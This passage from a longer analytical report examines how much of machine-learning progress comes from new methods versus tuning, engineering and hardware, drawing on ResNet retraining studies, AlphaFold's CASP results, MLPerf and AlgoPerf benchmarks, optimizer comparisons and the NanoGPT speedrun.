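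"ResNet strikes back" shows that giving two architectures the same training recipe is not enough for a fair comparison. It compares ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 was more accurate with a recipe tuned for it (79.9% to 79.6%), and DeiT-S was more accurate with a recipe tuned for DeiT-S (80.4% to 79.2%). When each used its own best recipe, DeiT-S led by 0.5 points, and by 1.3 on a newer set of test images. Small gaps can also arise by chance. Across 100 training runs of ResNet-50 with different random starting points, accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0%.

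### What architecture still added

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) began with a 200-layer ResNet and added improvements one at a time. The first eight changed only the training, and the last two changed the architecture.

| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-200 | 79.0% |
| Smoother learning-rate schedule | 79.3% |
| 350 passes through the data instead of 90 | 78.8% |
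| Averaging the weights over the course of training | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain answers) | 80.4% |
| Skipping random layers during training | 80.6% |
| Stronger data augmentation | 81.0% |
| Dropout | 80.7% |
| Smaller penalty on large weights | 82.2% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 82.9% |
| ResNet-D (small changes to how the network shrinks the image) | 83.4% |

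Changes to training accounted for 3.2 of the 4.4 points, nearly three-quarters. Several of them helped only in combination with others. Longer training at first lowered accuracy because the network overfitted, and it helped only after later changes had reduced overfitting. Dropout also lowered accuracy until the team reduced the penalty on large weights. Reducing that penalty produced the largest single gain, 1.5 points, though part of the credit belongs to the techniques that made a smaller penalty appropriate. Squeeze-and-excitation still added 0.7 points to a well-trained network, which suggests that the 2017 winners had found a real improvement.

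Architectural changes contributed more in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022). The team gradually altered ResNet-50 to resemble Swin-T, a vision transformer that compares image patches within small windows, but kept the network purely convolutional. They called the result ConvNeXt.

| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1% |
| Modern training recipe, 300 passes | 78.8% |
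| Different distribution of layers | 79.4% |
| Cutting the image into patches at the start | 79.5% |
| Filters that each process one channel, in a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks that widen in the middle | 80.6% |
| Reordered layers within each block | 79.9% |
| Larger filters, 7×7 instead of 3×3 | 80.6% |
| A smoother activation function | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4% |
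| A different type of normalization | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0% |

ConvNeXt beat Swin-T, the transformer it was modelled on, which scored 81.3% with about the same amount of arithmetic per image. The new training recipe had added 2.7 points, and changes to the architecture then added another 3.2. Liu and colleagues say that none of these designs was new, even for convolutional networks. Researchers had studied them separately over the previous decade but had never combined them all. The 3.2 points therefore came from combining known architectural designs.

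These studies show roughly how much of the gap was due to training. ResNet-50's 76.1% was 5.2 points below Swin-T. The recipe in the ConvNeXt study closed about half of that gap without changing the architecture, and Wightman and colleagues' recipe closed 71% with the same number of passes through the data. Their 600-pass recipe closed 83%. The higher figures probably overstate training's share of the gap, since Swin-T might also improve with equally careful tuning. DeiT-S gained 0.6 points that way.

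Comparing architectures by accuracy alone can also miss an advantage in efficiency. In Wightman and colleagues' results, EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.0% with 0.4 billion operations per image, while ResNet-34 needed 3.7 billion, about nine times as many, to reach 76.4%. But the ResNet was faster on their GPU, processing 4,862 images a second to EfficientNet's 3,701, because GPUs run its simpler operations more efficiently. Bello and colleagues similarly found that their improved ResNets ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets of similar accuracy on Google's TPU chips.

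More data raised scores too. Training first on a larger ImageNet collection of about 14 million images improved a large ConvNeXt's score from 85.5% to 87.5% with no change in architecture.

### Two estimates of algorithmic progress

Two studies have tried to measure progress on ImageNet as a whole. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from scratch until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, counted the FLOPs used, and tracked the lowest total achieved by each date. That total fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years, would have cut costs 11-fold over the same period.

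This is a direct measurement, but only at an accuracy that was already modest by 2015. It can't show how much later methods helped at the frontier, where AlexNet's design might not have reached the required accuracy with any practical amount of compute. Because it counts FLOPs, it may also overstate the time saved, as the comparison of EfficientNet with ResNet shows.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results. The model builds on scaling laws, formulas for how performance improves as compute and data grow, and treats better algorithms as multipliers on compute or data. A compute-augmenting advance lets researchers reach the same performance with less compute, and a data-augmenting advance lets them reach it with less data. Erdil and Besiroglu then used Shapley values to divide the improvement among compute,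 data and algorithms, an approach that Ho and colleagues later applied to text.

Erdil and Besiroglu's "Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" found that algorithms had contributed about as much as compute, mostly by making better use of it. Its central estimate is that algorithmic advances halved the compute required every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months implies a gain of about 650 times, while the interval implies anything from about 10 times to about 2 million times. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is compatible with this one, largely because the interval is so wide.

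Both studies count better training recipes and new architectures as algorithmic progress. The retraining results show that recipes were a large part of the improvement, and that many of the gains from recipes came from choosing settings well or combining known techniques. Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that algorithms mattered about as much as compute therefore doesn't mean that new methods mattered as much as compute.

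## AlphaFold and the protein-structure contest CASP

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. It offers stronger evidence than ImageNet for the value of new methods. Google's AI company DeepMind won CASP in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, a program whose central parts were new, whereas AlexNet won ImageNet in 2012 with an old architecture.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work, while reading the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is much easier. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) notes that biologists had billions of protein sequences but the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins.

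### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to solve or have not yet published, and the organisers release the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to send in predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. Entrants can't look up the answers, and they see no scores until the round is over, so they can't tune their models to a leaderboard as some Kaggle entrants do.

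The main score, the global distance test (GDT_TS), runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and measure how far a particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains that they then average the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) If the percentages are 40, 70, 90 and 100, the score is 75.

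A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. A score of 100 is very unlikely, because the experimental structures contain errors too. Trends in earlier rounds had suggested a limit of about 90. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' report on the 2020 round, counts predictions above that level as competitive with experiment.

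### The jumps of 2018 and 2020

For most of CASP's history, the best predictions started from a related protein of known structure, and scores fell sharply when there was none. In 2018, when DeepMind's first AlphaFold led the round, the trend line for the best scores rose above 60 even for the hardest proteins. *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes a convolutional network that predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids. A separate step then adjusted the protein's shape to fit those distances. The idea came from computer vision, and other groups were developing similar methods. CASP ranks teams by adding up their z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average entry. AlphaFold's total on the hardest proteins was 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the runner-up.

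AlphaFold 2, a complete redesign, had a much larger lead in 2020. Its total in CASP's *TS Analysis*, which covers proteins of all difficulties, was 244.0, compared with 92.1 for the next team. The trend line for the best predictions fell from about 95 for the easiest proteins to about 85 for the hardest. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 and that it usually scored above 80 on the hardest proteins, where the next-best predictions scored below 60.

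The result was so surprising that one assessor, Nick Grishin, remarked that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Cheating is implausible, because AlphaFold 2's predictions helped laboratories solve crystal structures they had been stuck on. Jumper and colleagues also tested the program on 3,144 protein chains whose structures became public after they had collected its training data. Its median error was 1.46 ångströms, compared with 0.96 on the CASP proteins, where the next-best method had a median error of 2.8.

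By 2020, automatic servers from other groups performed about as well as the best entries of 2018, so the field had caught up with the first AlphaFold in two years. Years of work on refinement, in which programs use physical simulation to improve a rough prediction, had achieved much less. CASP had added a category for refinement in 2008 because the organisers thought atomic accuracy would require it. In 2020, only four refinement methods improved their starting structures on average, and no refined structure was as accurate as AlphaFold 2's direct predictions.

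### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 first searches large databases for related sequences, often from other species, and lines them up so that matching positions share a column. This table is called a multiple sequence alignment. It helps predict a protein's shape because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a compensating mutation in the other. Columns that change together therefore suggest which parts of the chain are close to each other.

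The alignment then goes into the Evoformer, a network of 48 blocks that maintains two tables, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. The network updates both using attention, the central operation in transformers, which lets each entry draw on the most relevant other entries. Earlier systems extracted pair information from the alignment once and then discarded the alignment, whereas every Evoformer block uses each table to update the other.

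The pair table also has to describe a shape that can exist in three dimensions. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 4 apart, then A and C can't be more than 9 apart. So the Evoformer updates each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of the triangles that include that pair.

Next, the structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them step by step. It can temporarily break the chain, which makes it easier to correct one part without disturbing the rest. The training objective compares the predicted and true atom positions relative to each piece in turn. Because the whole program trains on the final structure, training can use errors in the coordinates to adjust the Evoformer too, whereas the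 first AlphaFold had learned only to predict intermediate quantities such as distances.

The program then feeds its output back into the same network and repeats the process, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. With four passes through 48 blocks, a prediction goes through 192 stages. For some proteins the right shape appeared within the first few layers, but for ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the predicted shape changed repeatedly and needed nearly the full depth of the network.

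Finally, AlphaFold 2 learned from sequences whose structures nobody had measured. In this method, called self-distillation, the team trained a first network on known structures, used it to predict about 350,000 more and kept its highest-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from real structures. They made the new network's task harder, for example by removing some of the related sequences, so that it couldn't simply reproduce the first network's answers.

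### One idea or many?

AlphaFold 2 is a novel method even on a narrow definition of novelty, because the Evoformer, the structure module and the main training objective were all new. But many of its ingredients had precedents. Attention came from language models, as did the technique of hiding parts of the sequence alignment and training the network to fill them in. Self-distillation and recycling resembled existing work in computer vision.

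Better data can't explain much of AlphaFold's lead over other teams. The known structures were in a public database, and several other teams also used BFD, the same large sequence database as DeepMind's team. Compute is harder to rule out, but the main training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, much less compute than the largest language models of the time used. That figure excludes the experiments that led to the design.

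In the contest, AlphaFold 2 ran the Evoformer several times on different samples of the alignment and combined the results. The team later found that a single run was as accurate, or nearly so, and eight times faster. The lead therefore did not depend on the kind of averaging that had helped to win the Netflix Prize and ImageNet.

To find out which parts mattered, Jumper and colleagues ran ablations on 87 protein domains from CASP and 2,261 other protein chains. (A domain is a section of a protein that folds as a unit.) They concluded that many different mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. Their paper also describes the effects of individual parts:

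| Part of the system | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of triangle update | Either kind alone gives accurate structures, but both together do better |
| Recycling | A marked improvement for little extra training time |
| Self-distillation | A considerable improvement, though the network was already highly accurate without it |
| Combining several runs of the Evoformer | Little or none |
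| Final adjustment using a physical model | None, though it removes impossible bond angles and lengths |
| BFD sequence database | 0.4 GDT points lost without it |
| MGnify, another sequence database | 0.7 points lost without it |
| Both databases | 6.1 points lost without them |

*Starting at Go*, a commentary on AlphaFold, interprets the ablations as showing that the components' separate contributions largely add up to the whole. The two databases are a clear exception. The losses from removing each one alone add up to 1.1 points, less than a fifth of the loss from removing both, because each can usually substitute for the other. These figures are averages, and while most proteins were barely affected, a few lost more than 20 points. AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than 100 helps little. The databases therefore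 matter most for proteins with few known relatives.

The two triangle updates overlap in a similar way. Ablations like these can show that no single component accounts for the improvement, but they can't measure precisely how much each component contributed, and they leave most of the design unchanged.

The best explanation is that DeepMind combined many ideas, some invented and some adapted, in a system where they worked well together. This took a great deal of engineering. The paper has 34 authors, and a smaller team with the same ideas might not have got them all to work. But the engineering went into building a new method, and other strong teams with access to the same structures came nowhere near its results by improving older methods.

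### Once everyone had AlphaFold

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, and most serious competitors soon built on it. CASP's later rounds therefore test whether progress comes in one large jump from a new method, followed by engineering on a shared base.

The 2022 round fits this pattern fairly well. The biggest gains were in predicting complexes, which are several proteins bound together. Entrants produced high-quality predictions for about 40% of the complexes in one assessment, up from 8% two years earlier, mainly because they now had AlphaFold 2 and a version of it adapted to complexes. The best teams beat the standard software by finding more related sequences, trying different alignments and generating many more candidate structures.

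By 2024 the leading entries for single proteins were close together, as these results from CASP's *groups analysis* show:

| Entry | Rank | Average GDT_TS | Domains predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang-Server | 1 | 87.6 | 84 |
| MULTICOM | 6 | 86.3 | 84 |
| AF3-server (AlphaFold 3) | 26 | 86.3 | 83 |
| ColabFold baseline (a public version of AlphaFold 2) | 42 | 84.0 | 69 |

The winner was only 1.3 points ahead of AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's newer model, and two entries with the same average to one decimal place ranked 20 places apart. The entries didn't all cover the same domains, so small differences in the averages mean little. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the progress since 2022 "very subtle". It attributes the growing number of teams that beat ColabFold to greater skill in using AlphaFold 2 and to the spread of AlphaFold 3.

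*Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* describes this engineering at KiharaLab, one of the best teams on complexes in 2024. The team ran three released versions of AlphaFold 2's weights on two alignments and added candidate structures from AlphaFold 3. Software scored the candidates, and experts made the final choice.

Choosing well among predicted structures can matter more than having a newer model. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering*, which describes the MULTICOM team's methods, compares AlphaFold 2 and 3 on 12 proteins. AlphaFold 2's top-ranked candidates scored 82.5 on average, and those from the team's own copy of AlphaFold 3 scored 83.8. If the team had always picked the best of AlphaFold 3's top five candidates, the average would have been 87.0. Perfect selection would thus have added 3.2 points, compared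 with 1.3 from the newer model. Nobody can select perfectly, and 12 proteins is a small sample. But the organisers also thought selection was worth studying. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) reports on a new test in which teams had to find the best structures in large pools of AlphaFold predictions.

Small gains on single proteins don't prove that researchers had run out of ideas, because there was little left to gain. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) describes the problem as largely solved, with barely any room to improve the backbone, the main chain that GDT measures. Protein complexes are a better test because many predictions of them were still poor. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports moderate improvement on complexes in 2024 and lists the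 release of AlphaFold 3 and heavy sampling by the top teams as the likely causes. So part of the improvement probably came from a new model, and the shared base was still changing.

In the same assessment, complexes of antibodies and their targets were a clear exception to the pattern. AlphaFold was weak on them, and a team called kozakovvajda succeeded more than 60% of the time, well ahead of everyone else, without using AlphaFold as its main framework.

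The organisers designed the 2026 round around such weaknesses. They described the 2024 results as suggesting "a performance plateau" and set up a separate category for immune complexes, which include antibodies bound to their targets (CASP, 2026). The first results came out at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary data, generates candidates with several prediction programs and selects the best, much as the leading teams had done in 2024. The account comes from the supercomputing centre itself and gives rankings without scores, so it is good evidence that a team could still win through engineering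 in 2026, but not that engineering had overcome AlphaFold's weakness on immune complexes.

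## MLPerf and AlgoPerf, contests that hold the model fixed

Entrants in the Netflix Prize, ImageNet and CASP could change their data, model and training all at once, so the causes of their gains are hard to separate. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs two contests that avoid much of this problem by fixing most of the system in advance. In MLPerf Training, entrants train the same models and compete mainly on hardware and software. In AlgoPerf, entrants use the same models and hardware, and can change only the training algorithm.

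### How MLPerf times a training run

An MLPerf result is the time a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. One of the first tasks was to train ResNet-50 until it classified 74.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that timing stops at a quality target because some shortcuts, such as less precise arithmetic, speed up every step but can leave the finished model less accurate. Training times also vary by chance, so entrants repeat each run several times, and the organisers drop the fastest and slowest times and average the rest.

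MLPerf has two divisions, which use the same data and quality measures. In the closed division, the model, optimizer and data processing must be mathematically equivalent to the organisers' reference version. Entrants may adjust only certain settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples processed before each weight update). The open division also allows different architectures, optimizers and data augmentation.

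Tuning could still give large companies an advantage in the closed division. The organisers therefore let entrants copy a rival's settings after the deadline and resubmit, provided they change nothing else. Several entries improved this way in the first two rounds.

### New chips, more chips and better software

MLPerf's first two rounds were six months apart and ran on the same kinds of hardware, so comparing them shows how much speed software could add. Mattson and colleagues report that the best 16-chip entries became 1.3 times faster on average, even though the organisers had raised some of the quality targets. Part of the speedup came from a rule change that allowed a newer optimizer for ResNet-50, rather than from systems work. The fastest entries overall relied heavily on more hardware, using on average 5.5 times as many chips as in the first round.

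The organisers often replace old tasks, but one appears in every round from late 2024 to November 2026. The task is to adapt Llama 2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-weight language model, by training a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. NVIDIA (2026) and the hardware news site Wccftech have published comparisons of chips on this task. *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (Mujtaba) gives more recent times. Hopper, Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin are successive generations of NVIDIA chips.

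| Round | Comparison, with equal numbers of chips | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Blackwell against Hopper | 2.2 | Wccftech |
| June 2025 | Blackwell against Hopper | 2.5 | NVIDIA |
| November 2025 | Blackwell Ultra against Hopper | Nearly 5 | NVIDIA |
| June 2026 | Blackwell Ultra against Blackwell | 1.4 | Mujtaba |
| November 2026 | Rubin against Blackwell Ultra | 1.5 | NVIDIA |

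Some of these figures include better software as well as better chips. Blackwell was 2.5 times as fast as Hopper in June 2025, and Blackwell Ultra was 1.4 times as fast as Blackwell. Multiplying the two gives 3.5, well short of 5. The missing factor of about 1.4 probably came largely from software. In November 2025, NVIDIA began training all its MLPerf language models mostly with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process. The June 2026 comparison better isolates the effect of the chips because both times come from the same round. Eight Blackwell GPUs took 7.9 minutes, and eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs took 5.6.

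Adding chips cut the time much further but used more total GPU time, so a record time in MLPerf can come from a less efficient use of compute. In the same round, 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs took 1.17 minutes and 512 took 0.40. The 512-GPU system had 64 times as many GPUs as the eight-GPU system but trained only 14 times faster, so the total rose from 45 GPU-minutes to 205. Chips in a large system spend more time exchanging data, and they usually need larger batches, which can add arithmetic. In an example from Mattson and colleagues, raising the batch size for ResNet-50 from about 4,000 images to 16,000 increased the computation by about 30%.

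Software gains on an unchanged chip have been smaller but have come quickly. AMD (2026), NVIDIA's main rival, reports that its MI355X chip became 19% faster on the Llama 2 task in seven months. Over the same two rounds, the cloud company Lambda became 23% faster on a smaller Llama model, cutting its time from 14.25 to 11.59 minutes with the same 72-GPU system.

Results for pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, allow a rough split of the speed gains between software and the number of chips. NVIDIA's best Blackwell time fell to 10 minutes in November 2025, 2.7 times faster than five months earlier. Entries with about 2,500 GPUs in each round show that 4-bit numbers and other software improvements made each GPU 1.42 times as productive. The remaining factor of 1.9 came from doubling the number of GPUs. On a logarithmic scale, software supplied about a third of the gain and extra chips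 about two-thirds. By June 2026, NVIDIA had reduced the time to 7.07 minutes, but this 1.4-fold speed-up took 1.6 times as many GPUs, so the output per GPU had not improved.

Chipmakers choose which of their results to compare, and output per GPU is NVIDIA's calculation, not an official MLPerf score. The underlying times are still good evidence that training can become several times faster without a change to the model or optimizer. They give almost no information about the value of new methods, because the closed division excludes most of them.

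### What an optimizer does

AlgoPerf tests the optimizer, which MLPerf's closed division mostly fixes. At each training step, the program calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how the error would change if that weight increased slightly. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, uses a more elaborate rule:

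new w = w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here w is the weight, η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero, and the last term, called weight decay, pulls the weight towards zero.

If a weight's gradient stays at 0.01, both m and √v are about 0.01, so the weight moves by about η at each step, ignoring weight decay. It would move just as far if the gradient stayed at 10. If the gradient alternates between 0.01 and −0.01, m is close to zero and the weight barely moves.

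AdamW scales the update to each weight separately. Shampoo and Muon, an optimizer that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, treat the weights in a layer as a matrix and account for how they relate to one another. This requires extra arithmetic at every step, so these methods save time only if they reduce the number of steps enough to make up for it.

### AlgoPerf's rules and first results

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first AlgoPerf contest, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Each entry had to train eight models on identical machines with eight GPUs. The tasks included reconstructing MRI scans, recognising speech, translating text and classifying ImageNet photographs. Entrants supplied an update rule with its learning-rate schedule, a way of selecting training examples and a batch size. They could not change the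 models, and only the batch size could vary by task.

The contest ranked entries separately under two sets of tuning rules. Under the external tuning rules, entrants specified one range of settings to search across all tasks. The organisers tried five combinations on each task and counted the fastest. Under the self-tuning rules, an entry had to work without outside tuning, and any time it spent adjusting its own settings counted towards its result.

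An entry's score depends on how close its times are to the fastest on each task. For every factor from 1 to 4, the organisers calculate the share of tasks on which the entry reached the target within that multiple of the fastest time, and then average these shares. An optimizer that is fastest on four of the eight tasks but fails on the others scores 0.5. One that takes twice as long as the fastest on every task scores 0.67, because its share is 0 for factors below 2 and 1 for the rest. The scoring therefore favours optimizers that work reliably across tasks.

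Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning. It needed about 28% less time on average than the organisers' baseline, a tuned version of AdamW called NAdamW, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast. The advantage varied a great deal between tasks. In this table, each time is a fraction of the time limit:

| Task | Tuned baseline | Distributed Shampoo | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | 0.42 | 0.18 | 57% |
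| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 53% |
| MRI reconstruction | 0.23 | 0.15 | 35% |
| Clicks on advertisements | 0.94 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Speech, Conformer network | 0.90 | 0.78 | 13% |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| Speech, DeepSpeech network | 0.65 | 0.62 | 5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Not reliably reached | Not reliably reached | – |

Researchers introduced Shampoo in 2018, so the contest confirmed the value of an existing method rather than producing a new one. The result is still useful because the baseline was carefully tuned and everyone used the same models.

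Schedule-Free AdamW won under the self-tuning rules and was the only entry there to beat the baseline, by about 8%. Training usually works best if the learning rate falls towards the end, so people have to decide in advance how long the run will last. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the weights during training instead, which removes the need for this planned decline. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) later compared it with other methods that try to set the learning rate automatically. Schedule-Free AdamW reached the target on seven of the eight tasks, and no other method did so on more than five. But it would have come only eighth under the external tuning rules.

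Kasimbeg and colleagues also found that engineering can easily outweigh differences of this size. Entrants could write their code in the software frameworks JAX or PyTorch, and the same computation could run up to 60% slower in PyTorch until the organisers adopted its newer features. On one speech task, a faster GPU routine halved the running time. The organisers brought most of the remaining gaps within 12%, but without that work an entrant's choice of framework could have mattered more than the choice of optimizer.

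### The 2026 round

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports AlgoPerf's next results, which cover 13 self-tuning entries on newer GPUs, with a language model as a ninth task. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching the target on six tasks.

The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, a newer method that adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. But its settings phased in that average over 500,000 steps, and none of the training runs was expected to last much beyond 113,000. The slower average therefore had little effect, and the entry was essentially a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the slower average came twelfth. Someone who saw only the ranking could have credited AdEMAMix with a result that came from tuning.

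Muon's results show the effect of tuning more directly. The organisers tested two sets of settings with two versions of the code, one of which divides Muon's extra arithmetic among the GPUs instead of repeating it on each:

| Code | Score with original settings | Score with better settings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.297 | 0.383 |
| Divided among GPUs | 0.314 | 0.423 |

The faster code added 0.017 with the original settings and 0.040 with the better ones. Averaged over both orders of making the two changes, as in the Shapley method, the settings account for 77% of the total improvement and the code for 23%.

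Whether Muon is faster than NAdamW depends on whether the optimizers are tuned separately for each task. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each optimizer and measured speed as the time limit divided by the time needed. With the best combination for each task, Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With one combination for all nine tasks, Muon averaged 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. Muon is therefore more useful to someone who can tune it for a particular model, which large AI companies can do more easily than most researchers.

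### How claimed speed-ups shrank

Outside contests, many researchers have claimed that their optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of these alternatives and found that AdamW had often been poorly tuned in the original comparisons. Several papers had used AdamW settings from GPT-3. On a model with about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

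When a baseline is poorly tuned, engineering looks like invention because the measured speed-up combines the gain from tuning with the gain from the new method. Suppose a new optimizer is 1.1 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW, and tuning makes AdamW 1.8 times as fast. The new optimizer is then about twice as fast as untuned AdamW (1.1 × 1.8), but on a logarithmic scale only 14% of that gain comes from the new method. Researchers found the same problem when they reran film-rating models from the Netflix Prize era.

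Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't solve this problem. Lion, one of the alternatives, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change significantly improved the result. They tuned on models with 130 million to 520 million weights and several amounts of training data, then used the pattern to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion weights.

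They measured the speed-up by estimating how much data AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's error, then dividing that by the amount the other optimizer had used. For a model of fixed size, this is close to a compute-equivalent gain, although it ignores the extra arithmetic in each step, which earlier work suggests good code can keep below 10%.

No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest methods, like Muon, treat weights as matrices, but their speedup over AdamW fell from as much as 1.4 times on the smallest model to about 1.1 times on the largest. There, they were no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a much simpler change to AdamW. The small improvement in prediction error also did not carry over to ten other benchmarks, where the AdamW model averaged 67.2% and the Muon model 67.0%.

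Even a tuned baseline can be misleading. Sophia's developers, who claimed a twofold speed-up, tuned AdamW's learning rate. But their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW work best at an unusually low learning rate. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the data properly, they found no significant advantage for Sophia on models with fewer than 500 million weights.

Tuning does not explain every gain. The matrix methods beat a carefully tuned AdamW by around 1.3 times across all the smaller models, and Shampoo's success in AlgoPerf supports the same conclusion. It is less certain which method is best. In another 2025 comparison, Semenov and colleagues ranked AdEMAMix and MARS above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, because the most thorough experiments by Semenov's team used much smaller batches.

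It is also uncertain whether the advantage holds in large models. A formula that Wen and colleagues fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, but this extrapolates to a model almost six times larger than any they trained. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a far larger model. Its engineers presumably expected a benefit, but we can't tell from the finished model how well a carefully tuned AdamW would have done.

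## The NanoGPT speedrun, record by record

The NanoGPT speedrun, which produced Muon, fixes the hardware and the training text but lets entrants change the model, the optimizer and the code, including most of what MLPerf and AlgoPerf hold constant. Its history is also unusually well documented. Nearly every record comes with its code and training logs, and researchers have sorted the records by where the ideas came from, how obvious they were and how much labour they took.

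### The rules

Entrants compete to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, in the least time on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that assigned the correct token a probability of 3.8% every time, out of about 50,000 possible tokens, would have a loss of 3.28.

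*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) takes its target from the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who had reproduced the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, in 45 minutes. Entrants may not alter the stream of training or validation tokens, and they must repeat their runs enough times to show that the average loss meets the target.

The rules allow everything else, with a few exceptions. In January 2025, one entrant beat the record at the time with a run of 2.77 minutes by dividing the text into tokens more efficiently. Jordan lists the run as notable but outside the rules. After the 21st record, Jordan also banned a software option that made each run about 3 seconds faster but needed about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

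Two sets of eight H100s can run at slightly different speeds, so a newcomer's raw time can't be compared directly with the record. METR describes an entrant who reran the code behind the 86.10-second record and got 86.74 seconds, then ran an improved version in 86.22. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the official record, which became 85.58 seconds.

The record stood at 6.7 seconds at the end of October 2026. Most of the analysis covers the 77 records up to March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

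### Four records

These four records show how different the contributions were. The last column gives each one's share of the 31-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

| Record | Change | Time before | Time after | Speed-up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26 | 7% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, an existing software tool | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 1.43 | 10% |
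| 18 | One setting lowered from 30 to 15 | 214 s | 204 s | 1.05 | 1.4% |
| 58 | Paired-head attention, a new architecture | 112.7 s | 109.2 s | 1.03 | 0.9% |

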